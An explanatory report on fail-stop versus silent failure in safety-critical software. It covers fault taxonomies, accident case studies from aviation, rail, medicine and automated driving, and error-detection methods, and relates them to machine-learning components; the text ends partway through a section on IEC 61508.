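# Software that stops when it fails and software that fails silently: what safety engineering offers AI components

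## What does it mean for software to stop on failure, or to fail silently?

Safety engineering is the discipline of keeping machines from hurting people when parts of them fail. In aircraft, cars, chemical plants and hospital equipment, many of those parts are now software, which can fail in two ways. A program may crash, freeze or report an error, and then whatever depends on it can stop relying on it. Or it may fail silently, which means it keeps running and gives a wrong answer that looks right. For example, a train can brake if its speed sensor goes dead, but if the sensor reads 40 km/h when the train is travelling at 90, nobody has a reason to brake.

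Safety engineers have spent decades making programs stop or raise an alarm instead of passing on a wrong answer. Machine learning has reopened the problem, because an image classifier that misreads a road sign still returns the name of a road sign, and a language model that gets a drug dose wrong still returns a well-formed sentence containing a dose. Readers need the engineers' terms to ask whether their methods work on such components. These terms are more exact than everyday speech, and one of them, "silent", means nearly the opposite of what it usually does.

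### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures, errors and faults, terms that most people use interchangeably. A *failure* is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.

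Suppose a car's computer stores the current speed, 60 km/h, as a 16-bit binary number, in which 60 is 32 + 16 + 8 + 4. A charged particle strikes the memory chip and changes the bit worth 32 from 1 to 0, so the memory now holds 28. The strike is the fault, and the wrong value is the error. If the next sensor reading overwrites the value before any program uses it, the error disappears and no failure occurs. But if the speed module sends 28 to the cruise control, the module has failed.

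For the cruise control, the bad message is an external fault. It causes an error in the cruise control's own calculation, which now puts the car's speed 32 km/h too low, and the cruise control then fails by opening the throttle. So the same event can be a failure or a fault, depending on where one draws the boundary of the component. A programming bug is also a fault, and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

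How easy the error is to detect depends on which bit flips. If the particle had hit the top bit, the stored speed would have been 32,828 km/h, and even the simplest plausibility check would have rejected it. Such a check would accept 28 km/h, because that is an ordinary speed for a car.

Avižienis and colleagues also measure failure against what the system is for. A program can meet its written specification and still fail, because the specification left something out. People may recognise this only from the damage, and Avižienis and colleagues concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". That was probably a minor problem for a speed sensor, but it is a larger one for a component that recognises stop signs, since nobody can write down in full what a stop sign looks like.

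### The ways an output can be wrong

The same paper classifies failures from four viewpoints. An output can have the wrong content (28 instead of 60) or the wrong timing (60, but half a second too late for the brakes). When both are wrong, the component has either halted, so that its output freezes or stops, or become erratic, as when a broken unit sends junk messages over a network.

Detectability is a separate property of a failure. A failure is *signalled* if a mechanism checks the service, finds the loss and sends a warning; otherwise it is *unsignalled*. The checking mechanism can itself fail by missing a real failure or raising a false alarm.

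When an output has several users, a failure is *consistent* if they all receive the same wrong thing and *inconsistent* if they do not. In an inconsistent failure, some users may receive the correct value. The remaining viewpoint is severity, which ranges from minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service, to catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater.

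In these terms, a silent failure is an unsignalled content failure. It is often consistent too, which makes it harder to notice. The dashboard and the cruise control receive the same wrong value, so comparing what they received does not reveal the error.

### Fail-stop processors

A designer who cannot prevent failures can still try to restrict which kinds occur. The best-known restriction comes from *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983). A fail-stop processor halts automatically in response to any internal failure, before the effects of that failure become visible. Schneider spelled out this definition as three conditions in *Byzantine Generals in Action* (1984).

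1. *Halt on failure.* The processor halts instead of making an erroneous change of state that other processors could see.
2. *Failure status.* Any processor can detect that another has failed and therefore halted.
3. *Stable storage.* Part of the processor's storage survives every failure intact, and other processors can always read it. The rest is lost.

Halting keeps wrong values from spreading, but it leaves the job undone. To resume the job, another processor must be able to detect the halt and read a surviving record of how far the work had got. Detection also distinguishes fail-stop from a crash. In lecture notes from UNSW, the Australian university, a server that crashes works correctly until it halts, whereas a fail-stop server halts in a way its clients can recognise.

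No real processor meets the three conditions, and Schneider wrote that most are not even good approximations. A perfect one cannot be built, because with finite hardware a finite number of failures could disable every error detector. He therefore designed an approximation, the *k-fail-stop processor*, which behaves like the ideal unless more than *k* of its components fail. For *k* = 1, two processors run the same program while three others each keep a copy of the stable storage. Whenever the program writes to that storage, the storage processors compare the two requests. If the requests differ, or one fails to arrive, the storage processors signal a halt and set a "failed" flag that any other processor can read.

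The halt in this design comes from comparing what the two processors write, so the faulty processor does not have to diagnose itself. The comparison works only if the two processors fail independently. A cosmic ray is very unlikely to corrupt both in the same way, but a bug in the program makes both write the same wrong value, and the storage processors detect no difference. A machine can therefore be fail-stop for hardware faults but not for faults in its own software. Avižienis and colleagues make the more general point that identical channels suit hardware faults, while a design fault that recurs reliably calls for channels designed separately by different people.

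### Byzantine failure and what it costs

The opposite extreme from fail-stop is a component that may do anything after a failure, including sending different values to different recipients. Lamport, Shostak and Pease described this kind of failure in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), using an allegory of generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger while some of them are traitors. Hardware can fail this way without malice. For example, a faulty unit can put a marginal signal on a wire that some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

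A service can survive failures by running replicas, which are identical copies on separate processors. The number it needs depends on how the designer assumes they can fail. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) shows that *t* + 1 fail-stop replicas are enough to survive *t* failures, because any replica still producing output produces correct output. If failures can be Byzantine, the designer needs 2*t* + 1 replicas and a majority vote.

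That vote is reliable only if the working replicas all started from the same input, and guaranteeing this requires still more units. Suppose a sensor unit sends 60 to processor A, and processor B tells A that the sensor sent it 28. Either the sensor sent two different values or B is misreporting, but A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot determine which unit is faulty. Lamport and colleagues showed that, with ordinary unsigned messages, tolerating *m* faulty units requires at least 3*m* + 1 units in all. Surviving a single failure therefore takes two, three or four units, depending on what one assumes and which part of the job one is protecting.

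Lamport and colleagues note that designers often save money by assuming that a computer "may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly". They add that designers who need extremely high reliability cannot make that assumption.

Engineers use several other terms of the same family, and the table sets them side by side.

| Term | After a failure | The speed module, for example |
|---|---|---|
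| Fail-stop | The component halts before a wrong output escapes, and others can tell | Sends no wrong speed and sets a "failed" flag |
| Fail-silent | The component gives correct output or none, perhaps without notice | Messages simply cease |
| Fail-safe | The system goes to a condition without unacceptable risk | Cruise control disengages and alerts the driver |
| Fail-operational | The function continues, perhaps in reduced form | A second speed module takes over |
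| Byzantine | The component may do anything | Sends 60 to the dashboard and 28 to the cruise control |

Sources differ on what it means to fail safe. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. NC State's course slides *Dependable Systems* (2025) describe failing safe as moving to a safe mode and then stopping. The car industry uses the term *safe state*. FAME's *Safe state* (2025) gives the ISO 26262 definition as an operating mode, in case of a failure, "without an unreasonable level of risk".

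*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) found that publications on automated driving widely use terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them. The paper reserves "fail-operational" for systems that keep full performance after a failure, and calls those that continue with reduced service "fail-degraded". The rest of this report uses "fail-operational" in the looser sense, which covers both.

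The terms can also describe either a component or the whole system. Two fail-stop speed modules can provide a fail-operational speed service, since either can continue when the other halts. A fail-stop component makes a system fail-safe only if the system can do without that component. A car can do without cruise control, but an airliner can't do without its flight controls.

### Two meanings of "silent"

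Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" to mean that a system produces no output and so delivers no service at all, as when a computer on a network stops sending messages. Kangasharju's lecture course *Distributed Systems* similarly explains "fail-silent" as "seems to have crashed".

Programmers and users mean something else when they complain that a program "failed silently". They mean that it kept producing output, and that it delivered wrong output as if it were right, with no error signal. An engineer who builds a fail-silent component is trying to prevent this. From here on, this report uses "silent failure" only in the everyday sense and does not use the engineering term.

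### What a machine-learning component is

A machine-learning component is a mathematical function fitted to data. Nobody writes rules for recognising a 30 km/h sign. Developers collect thousands of labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the function's internal numbers, its *parameters*, until its answers match most of the labels. In use, the function accepts any image of the right size and computes a raw score for each sign on its list. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns the raw scores *z* into positive numbers that add up to 1:

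*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

With three signs and raw scores of 5, 1 and 1, the results are about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The classifier reports the first sign, with a *confidence score* of 0.96. The formula only compares the listed signs with one another, so a photograph of a pizza advertisement also yields three numbers that add up to 1, and the largest may well be high. A language model similarly computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats.

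Developers measure a model's accuracy on test images that they kept out of training, so the result describes its accuracy on images like those. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the inputs a model receives in use and the ones its developers trained and tested it on, such as snow on the signs, a new camera, or a country whose signs use another typeface.

Suppose a car's road-sign classifier sends its readings to a speed controller and to the dashboard, and the car passes a 30 sign. If the camera cable breaks and the classifier halts and posts a "failed" flag, it has behaved as a fail-stop component should. If the program just crashes, the controller receives nothing. The controller can treat that gap as a failure if the classifier normally sends a message for every camera frame. If the classifier sends a message only when it finds a sign, the controller can't distinguish a crash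 from a road without signs.

In a timing failure, the correct reading, "30", arrives two seconds late, by which time a car at 60 km/h has travelled 33 metres. An erratic classifier might switch between 30, 80 and "no entry" from frame to frame. In an inconsistent failure, the dashboard shows 30 while the controller receives 80, so a driver who checks the dashboard sees nothing wrong.

The classifier can also misread the sign, for example when snow covers part of it, and return "80" to every recipient. If the confidence score is 0.41 and the software withholds any reading below 0.7, the failure is signalled. The same rule will sometimes withhold a correct reading, which is a false alarm. If the score is 0.97, the failure is silent, because the controller receives the reading on time and in the right format, with nothing to indicate that it is wrong.

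The fault is harder to locate here than it was with the flipped bit. The camera worked, the processor executed every instruction correctly, and the parameters are the ones that training produced. The best candidate is what Avižienis and colleagues call a development fault, perhaps a training set with no snow in it, which lay dormant until a snowy sign activated it. The NC State slides list a similar kind of failure, in which the inputs and internal state are both good but the design did not consider them. The error must be somewhere in the intermediate numbers between image and label, but nobody can point to it because nobody specified what those numbers should be. Schneider's comparison of two processors would not help either, because two copies of the classifier on two healthy processors would agree on 80.

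## When is stopping safer than carrying on?

If the sign classifier had halted instead of returning 80, the car would have lost little, because the speed controller could have kept to the last limit it had or asked the driver. Patients died because a radiotherapy machine carried on in the wrong state, but halting can also do serious harm. A rocket broke up because its navigation units stopped. In both cases, and in the others below, the outcome depended on whether the system could reach a safe state in time and whether anything else did the failed part's work until then.

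### Machines that carried on

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a metal target, using about a hundred times the current used for electron treatment. A turntable moved the target into the beam's path. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine massively overdosed six people, and at least three died of their injuries. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) is the standard account and draws largely on regulators' files and court papers.

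In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any edit made during that time. The machine then fired at X-ray strength with no target in the way. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later estimates put the dose between 16,500 and 25,000.

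This failure was only partly silent, because the machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code its documentation barely explained. The dose readout showed far too little radiation, probably because the huge current had saturated the chambers that measured the dose. The operator was used to frequent, harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again.

The older Therac-20 gives a good idea of what a real stop would have done. Its software had a version of the same bug, but independent hardware cut off the beam when the settings did not match. At the University of Chicago, students' typing errors blew fuses and hurt nobody. Turning the beam off is an excellent safe state for radiotherapy, because a patient who misses a session can usually come back the next day.

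An aircraft can't switch off in cruise, but one of its components can if the aircraft carries spares. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas flight 72 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011).

The A330 has three units that supply airspeed, altitude and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began to send brief false spikes and marked much of the false data as valid. To filter out such spikes, the flight-control computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live one. When two spikes came about 1.2 seconds apart, the second arrived just as the computers returned to the live value, so they accepted it. They then responded as they would to a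 real stall and pushed the nose down. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, recounts that the Australian investigators blamed both this design limitation and the faulty unit.

If the unit had stopped and signalled that it had stopped, the computers would have used the other two. Something similar happened in December 2008, when the same type of unit failed in a similar way on another Qantas A330. The crew followed a new Airbus procedure, switched the unit off and returned to Perth without a pitch-down. This is weaker evidence than the blown fuses in Chicago, because the spacing of spikes that caused a pitch-down was rare and might not have occurred even if the unit had stayed on.

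### The JetBlue pitch-down of October 2025

The most recent case is less settled. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced by the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025). The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent after four or five seconds, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

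Published injury counts range from 10 to 22. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) gave an early figure of at least 15 people taken to hospital. An NTSB notice of 7 November, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, listed 10 injuries. The preliminary report of January 2026 raised the total to 22, all minor, among four flight attendants and 18 passengers. The January figure is the best one to use because it is the latest and the only one broken down by role and severity. All the injuries could be classed as minor even though some people went to hospital, because US rules count most injuries as minor unless they involve, for example, a serious fracture or more than 48 hours in hospital.

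The suspected source was one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus' alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC hardware, the ELAC B, when it runs software version L104. Earlier versions on the same hardware did not have the problem. The suspected fault is a flipped bit, like the one that turned 60 km/h into 28.

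The evidence for a flipped bit is indirect. According to SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except radiation. SIDC also notes that no solar particle storm was in progress that day, so a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a likelier cause than the Sun. The European aviation regulator EASA is more guarded. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor".

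The computer should have been protected against this. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a technical paper on the company's flight-control computers, describes each computer as having a command channel, which moves the control surface, and a monitoring channel, which checks that the command channel is working correctly. Neither Airbus nor the investigators have publicly explained why the monitoring failed to prevent the pitch-down.

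JetBlue's maintenance entry, which AeroInside reprints, records a pitch fault in ELAC 2, so some mechanism flagged a fault at some point. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigators, BEA, says the event probably occurred during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. Together these suggest that the monitoring worked, but that the elevators moved before or during the switchover. This is an inference, because the public record does not give the order of events.

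In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026), a safety engineer who worked on the Airbus A380's landing-gear software, offers another explanation. He suspects that L104 introduced a function that no other channel cross-checked, and that the software did not keep spare copies of its critical data. He says this is a guess. In his explanation the monitoring had a gap, whereas in the switchover explanation it responded too late or too roughly.

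A clean halt of ELAC 2 would probably have been uneventful. According to *Flight Control Panels*, FlyByWire's documentation for a flight simulator, ELAC 2 normally drives the elevators, and two of the spoiler computers can provide simpler pitch control. But if the switchover itself caused the jolt, the backup also had to take over smoothly, starting close to the elevators' existing position.

On 28 November 2025 EASA ordered airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The worst case it considered was an elevator movement violent enough to exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 of 2,007 US-registered aircraft might need the change, at three hours' work each. Worldwide the recall covered around 6,000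 aircraft, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the work, according to SIDC.

Regulators could act that fast because a parked airliner is already in a safe state. Grounding thousands of aircraft cost money and spoiled people's holidays, but shutting down the same computers in the air would have required something to take over from them on every flight.

### Machines that stopped

The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, carried two identical inertial reference units, which work out the rocket's position and attitude from its own motion, so that one could substitute for the other. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after main-engine ignition, both units shut down, so the substitute was useless. The rocket swerved, broke up and destroyed itself.

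The official inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the shutdown to the conversion of a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster, and the number became too large. The processor raised an error, and the unit reported the failure, saved a record and shut down, as its specification required. The backup had done the same 72 milliseconds earlier because it ran the same software on nearly the same data.

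The active unit then put a diagnostic pattern on the data line, and the main computer read it as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened. In Schneider's terms, the unit had halted but the computer did not detect the halt, so the computer failed silently.

Carrying on would almost certainly have been better. The calculation that overflowed belonged to a routine that aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. If the software had capped the number at 32,767 and continued, the rest of the unit could have kept supplying usable attitude data. The board said the units could have continued to provide their best estimates, and it recommended that sensors not stop doing so. It also criticised a design culture that treated failures as random hardware breakdowns, for which shutting down one unit and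 switching to its twin is a sensible response.

I would not read that as a general rule in favour of best estimates, because the problem on Qantas Flight 72 was a unit that kept sending data.

 

The two cases differ in what backup was available. The A330 had two healthy units to fall back on, but the rocket had none once both of its units had shut down, so even a poor estimate would have been better than no estimate.

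The UK's air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023 repeated part of the pattern without endangering anyone in the air. A system at NATS, the country's air traffic control provider, extracts the UK airspace portion of each route from airlines' flight plans. That morning it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris that included two waypoints abbreviated DVL, one at Devils Lake in North Dakota and the other at Deauville in France. The software looked for the point where the flight left UK airspace and matched it to the wrong DVL, which put the exit before the entry.

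The software could not process the route, so it raised a critical error and took itself out of service, according to NATS's *Major Incident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2023). The backup received the same plan and did the same. Both stopped within about 20 seconds, and staff had to enter flight plans by hand. NATS had around four hours of plans in storage, but engineers took longer than that to restore the system, so NATS restricted the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review commissioned by the UK Civil Aviation Authority.

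NATS argued that the software was right to stop, because a wrong route on a controller's screen could contribute to a collision. That is a fair reason to reject the flight plan it could not process, but a weaker reason to reject every plan after it. The software could have set that plan aside, alerted a person and moved on to the next. It had handled millions of plans correctly, and nothing about this one suggested that it would mishandle the others.

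### How long is there to reach a safe state?

A stop also has a deadline. ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard, uses the term *fault-tolerant time interval* for the time between a fault and the harm it could lead to if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and finish reacting within that interval:

*t*(detect) + *t*(react) < *t*(fault-tolerant)

Suppose a steering fault accelerates a car sideways at 2 m/s². If the car is 1.8 metres wide and in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side and crosses the line after √(2 × 0.85 / 2), or about 0.92 seconds. A monitor that takes half a second to confirm the fault leaves about 0.4 seconds to correct the steering. Stopping the car takes far longer, so the steering has to keep working in some form while the car slows down.

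The interval and the safe state differ a great deal between industries.

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | What must work until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | At rest, clear of fire and smoke | About 25 seconds from 90 km/h, braking at 1 m/s² | Brakes |
| Airliner in cruise | Parked on the ground | Tens of minutes, or hours over an ocean | Flight controls, power and basic instruments |
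| Car on a motorway | Stopped away from traffic | Seconds to stop in lane, longer to reach a shoulder or exit | Steering, brakes and some view of the road |
| Infusion pump | Depends on the drug | Immediate for some drugs, but for others only once a replacement is running | Delivery of any drug the patient cannot go without |
| Nuclear reactor | Chain reaction stopped and core cooled | Seconds for the chain reaction, much longer for the heat | Cooling |

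Trains come closest to being safe whenever they are stopped, so railway engineers could build signalling around the rule that any failure means stop. But the rule has exceptions. In November 1972 a Japanese express caught fire in the Hokuriku Tunnel, and the crew stopped the train, as the rules required. Thirty people died, most from the smoke. Japan's railways later changed the rules so that a burning train would keep going until it was out of the tunnel.

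The designer of an infusion pump can't choose a single safe state without knowing which drug the pump will deliver, because stopping can be right for one drug and dangerous for another. A pump that delivers an opioid painkiller too fast can stop the patient's breathing, so it should halt and sound an alarm if it detects a possible fault. Noradrenaline, which holds up the blood pressure of patients in shock, lasts only a couple of minutes in the body. If a pump delivering it halts, the patient's blood pressure can collapse before a nurse has fetched another pump.

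A reactor trip drops or drives control rods into the core and ends the chain reaction within seconds. But the radioactive material left in the fuel still produces heat, at first roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's previous output. For a reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, that is around 200 megawatts. At Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, the three operating reactors tripped correctly when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out most of the power for the systems that should have removed the remaining heat, and all three cores melted.

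### Degraded modes

Where a full stop is dangerous, engineers usually provide a *degraded mode*, a reduced service that depends on fewer parts and works without the one that failed.

Airbus flight controls have several such levels. In normal operation, the computers interpret the pilot's stick movements and prevent manoeuvres that would stall or overstress the aircraft. After certain failures, they switch to an alternate mode, which drops some of those protections. The next level down is a direct mode, in which the stick more or less sets the position of the control surfaces. Each level needs less data than the one above it and leaves more to the pilots.

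According to Airbus, the autopilot on aircraft without a more recent modification needs at least two independent airspeed sources that agree, and disconnects if it loses data from two of the three air-data units. With only one source left, it could not distinguish a correct airspeed from a false one. Disconnecting avoids a silent failure, but it works only if the pilots can take over at short notice, which people do not always do well.

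Some systems can keep working in a limited way instead of stopping completely. Many infusion pumps slow to a trickle after finishing a programmed dose, so that the line does not clot before a nurse arrives. A car with a faulty accelerator sensor may limit its engine to low power, which is enough to get off the road. If the sign classifier stops, its car could use the speed limits in a stored map, provided that somebody keeps the map up to date.

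Degraded modes give something up, and sometimes it is a safety feature. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* describes the suspect A320 software as an update to protect against in-flight loss of control. Airlines that went back to the earlier version presumably lost that extra protection for a time. Regulators evidently preferred an aircraft without it to one whose elevators might move without being commanded.

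### The minimal-risk manoeuvre

Automated cars have no backup driver, or at best an inattentive one. Their designers therefore plan a *minimal-risk manoeuvre*, which the car performs by itself when it cannot continue the trip. The manoeuvre ends in a *minimal-risk condition*, which SAE International's standard vocabulary for automated driving describes as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The word "minimal" is deliberate, because a car stopped on a road is less safe than a stopped train.

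Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, the system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it waits at least ten seconds after the request, then turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may do this without waiting.

At 130 km/h, the top speed the regulation has allowed since a 2022 amendment, a car covers 361 metres in those ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. So after the system requests help, it must still drive for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre. A component that halts when it fails cannot do that, so the car needs a second one unless the failure is mild enough to leave the first usable.

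Where the car stops also matters, because a car that stops in its lane shifts some of its risk to the drivers behind it. The UK Department for Transport's *Smart Motorway Safety* (2020) found a higher risk of collisions between moving and stopped vehicles on motorways without a permanent hard shoulder, although those roads were in most respects at least as safe as conventional motorways.

Speeds are lower in a city, but many cars can stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they may proceed. In its account of the outage, Waymo wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests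 for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

Waiting was reasonable for a single car, because a wrong guess at a dark junction could have put it in front of cross traffic, while waiting only held up a few drivers. Waiting became riskier when many cars did it for the same reason and blocked streets that emergency crews might need. Remote staff were supposed to take over, but they had capacity only for the scattered requests of an ordinary day. As with the flight plans, the fallback could handle an isolated failure but not one that affected many cases at once.

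Pulling over can be more dangerous than staying put. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over to clear the lane, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually the safer choice, but here that depended on what the car had hit, which the software got wrong. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

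## How do conventional systems catch errors before they do harm?

A machine can respond to an error only if something detects it. Engineers usually look for signs of trouble that are easy to check, such as two processors that disagree or a message that arrives late, and rarely try to prove that an output is right while the machine is running. Some errors produce none of these signs, so safety-related computers usually combine several methods, and their designers estimate how many errors still go undetected.

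### Duplicate and compare

In a *lockstep* processor, two cores on one chip run the same instructions on the same inputs, and a small circuit compares their outputs at every clock cycle. If the outputs differ, the circuit raises an error and the chip stops or resets. Designers often run one core a couple of cycles behind the other, so that a dip in voltage hits them at different points in the program and is less likely to corrupt both in the same way. Chips that control brakes and steering commonly use this design.

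The comparison doesn't depend on what the program is for, so the same circuit can catch a wrong speed or a wrong drug dose. But a mismatch doesn't show which core is at fault, so both have to stop, and something else has to take over if the function must continue. As with Schneider's two processors, the comparison misses errors that affect both cores alike, such as those caused by a bug in the program, a false sensor reading or a fault in a shared clock.

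Aircraft flight-control computers use a looser version, in which the command and monitoring channels each do their own calculation. If different teams wrote the software for the two channels, the comparison can also catch some programming errors, unless both teams made the same one. The channels read their sensors at slightly different moments, so their answers seldom match exactly and engineers have to choose a tolerance. If healthy channels can differ by 0.3 degrees of elevator movement, a tolerance of 0.2 degrees would repeatedly shut down a working computer, while a tolerance of 5 degrees would let a 4-degree error continue indefinitely.

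Engineers also choose how long a mismatch must last before the monitor acts, so that a momentary glitch doesn't shut down a computer. If they choose a tenth of a second, the elevator can follow a wrong command for that long. Even a monitored computer, like the one suspected in the JetBlue pitch-down, can therefore move a control surface the wrong way before the monitor stops it.

### Error-correcting codes

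Storing everything twice would double the memory needed, so computer memories use codes that need fewer extra bits. The simplest code adds one *parity bit*, chosen to make the total number of ones even. The speed 60 is 111100 in binary, which has four ones, so its parity bit is 0. If a particle flips the first bit, the number becomes 011100, or 28, which has three ones, and the memory controller reports an error. If two bits flip, however, the count is still even and the parity check misses the error.

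More check bits can locate an error as well as detect it. In a code that the mathematician Richard Hamming published in 1950, seven positions hold four data bits and three check bits. The check bits sit in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each one keeps the count of ones even across its own group:

- check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

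If bit 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail while check 1 passes. The numbers of the failed checks add up to 6, so the controller flips bit 6 back. An eighth bit, which makes the number of 1s in the whole group even, lets the controller distinguish one flip from two. It can report a double flip but cannot repair it.

This code fails when three bits flip. The overall count is odd, just as it is after a single flip, so the controller changes a correct bit and passes on the wrong data as valid. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out two further gaps: errors that arise during a computation, and errors on communication paths that have no code. If a processor miscalculates a speed as 28 and stores it, the memory attaches a valid parity bit to 28 and returns 28 on every later read.

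### Watchdog timers

A *watchdog timer* checks a program's timing but not its output. It is a counter, preferably with its own clock, that runs down from, say, 100 milliseconds, and the program has to reset it before it reaches zero. If the program has crashed or is stuck in a loop, it doesn't reset the counter, and the watchdog restarts the processor or switches its outputs off. A *windowed* watchdog also trips when the reset comes too early, which can reveal that the program has skipped part of its work.

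A watchdog would let the speed controller distinguish a crashed sign classifier from a road without signs. It would not catch a classifier that always returned "80" for a 30 sign, if the answers arrived on time. Programmers can also defeat a watchdog by accident, by putting the reset in a background routine that keeps running after the main program has frozen. A safer design has every important task set a flag when it finishes, and resets the counter only if all the flags are set.

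### Range and plausibility checks

Many industrial sensors send their readings as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 milliamps as the lowest reading. A cut wire carries no current, so the controller can tell it from an empty tank. If the scale started at zero, the two would look the same and the failure would be silent. *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists a current outside the 4–20 milliamp range among the ways a pressure sensor can fail. It also lists readings higher or lower than the true value, which a range check misses if they stay within the range.

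A rate check, which tests how fast a value changes, is stricter than a range check. If a car's speed readings arrive every 10 milliseconds, a drop from 60 to 28 km/h between two of them implies a deceleration of about 890 m/s². Hard braking on a dry road produces about 10 m/s², so a rate check rejects the 28, which a range check accepts. However, a rate check still accepts a reading that has stuck at 60 or that drifts by 1 km/h every minute. To catch those errors, engineers can compare the speed with related values, such as engine speed and gear.

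All of these checks depend on what engineers already know about the quantity being checked. They know a great deal about how a car's speed can behave, but much less about what speed limit the next road sign should show. Both 30 and 80 are real speed limits, and the limit can change abruptly from one sign to the next.

### Recovery blocks

*System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) presents the *recovery block*, a method meant to handle both malfunctioning hardware and the design errors that remain in software after testing.

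1. The program saves its current state.
2. It runs its main routine.
3. It applies an *acceptance test* to the result.
4. If the result passes, the program continues. If the result fails, the program restores the saved state, runs an alternate routine that someone designed differently, and applies the test again.
5. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to whatever called it.

The last step turns a wrong result into a signalled failure only if the test rejects that result. Suppose the main routine must sort the numbers 3, 1 and 2. A simple acceptance test checks that the output is in ascending order and still adds up to 6. The correct answer, "1, 2, 3", passes, but so does "2, 2, 2". A better test, which also checked that every number appears as often as it did in the input, would catch every mistake. Sorting is unusual because a right answer is easy to recognise.

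Avižienis notes that an acceptance test must be specific to each service, whereas a program that compares the outputs of several versions can use one general procedure. When nobody knows a full test for the answer, the designer has to settle for a plausibility check.

Adding more alternates doesn't make up for a weak test. If the main routine is wrong once in 10,000 runs and the test catches 90 per cent of its wrong results, one run in 100,000 still delivers a wrong result silently. The alternates don't run in those cases because they start only when the test rejects a result. Restoring the saved state can't undo a physical action, such as injecting a drug, so the test must come before the output takes effect. The whole sequence must also finish within the fault-tolerant time interval.

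### How IEC 61508 counts what gets through

Typical electronic components have between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ faults per hour, according to Pataricza's *Towards using ML in critical applications*. The strictest safety functions are allowed only 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹. Error detection and redundancy have to reduce the rate by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and engineers need a way to calculate whether they do.

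The usual approach comes from IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronics. Its basic unit is the *safety function*, such as a pressure sensor, a controller and a valve that together shut off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high.

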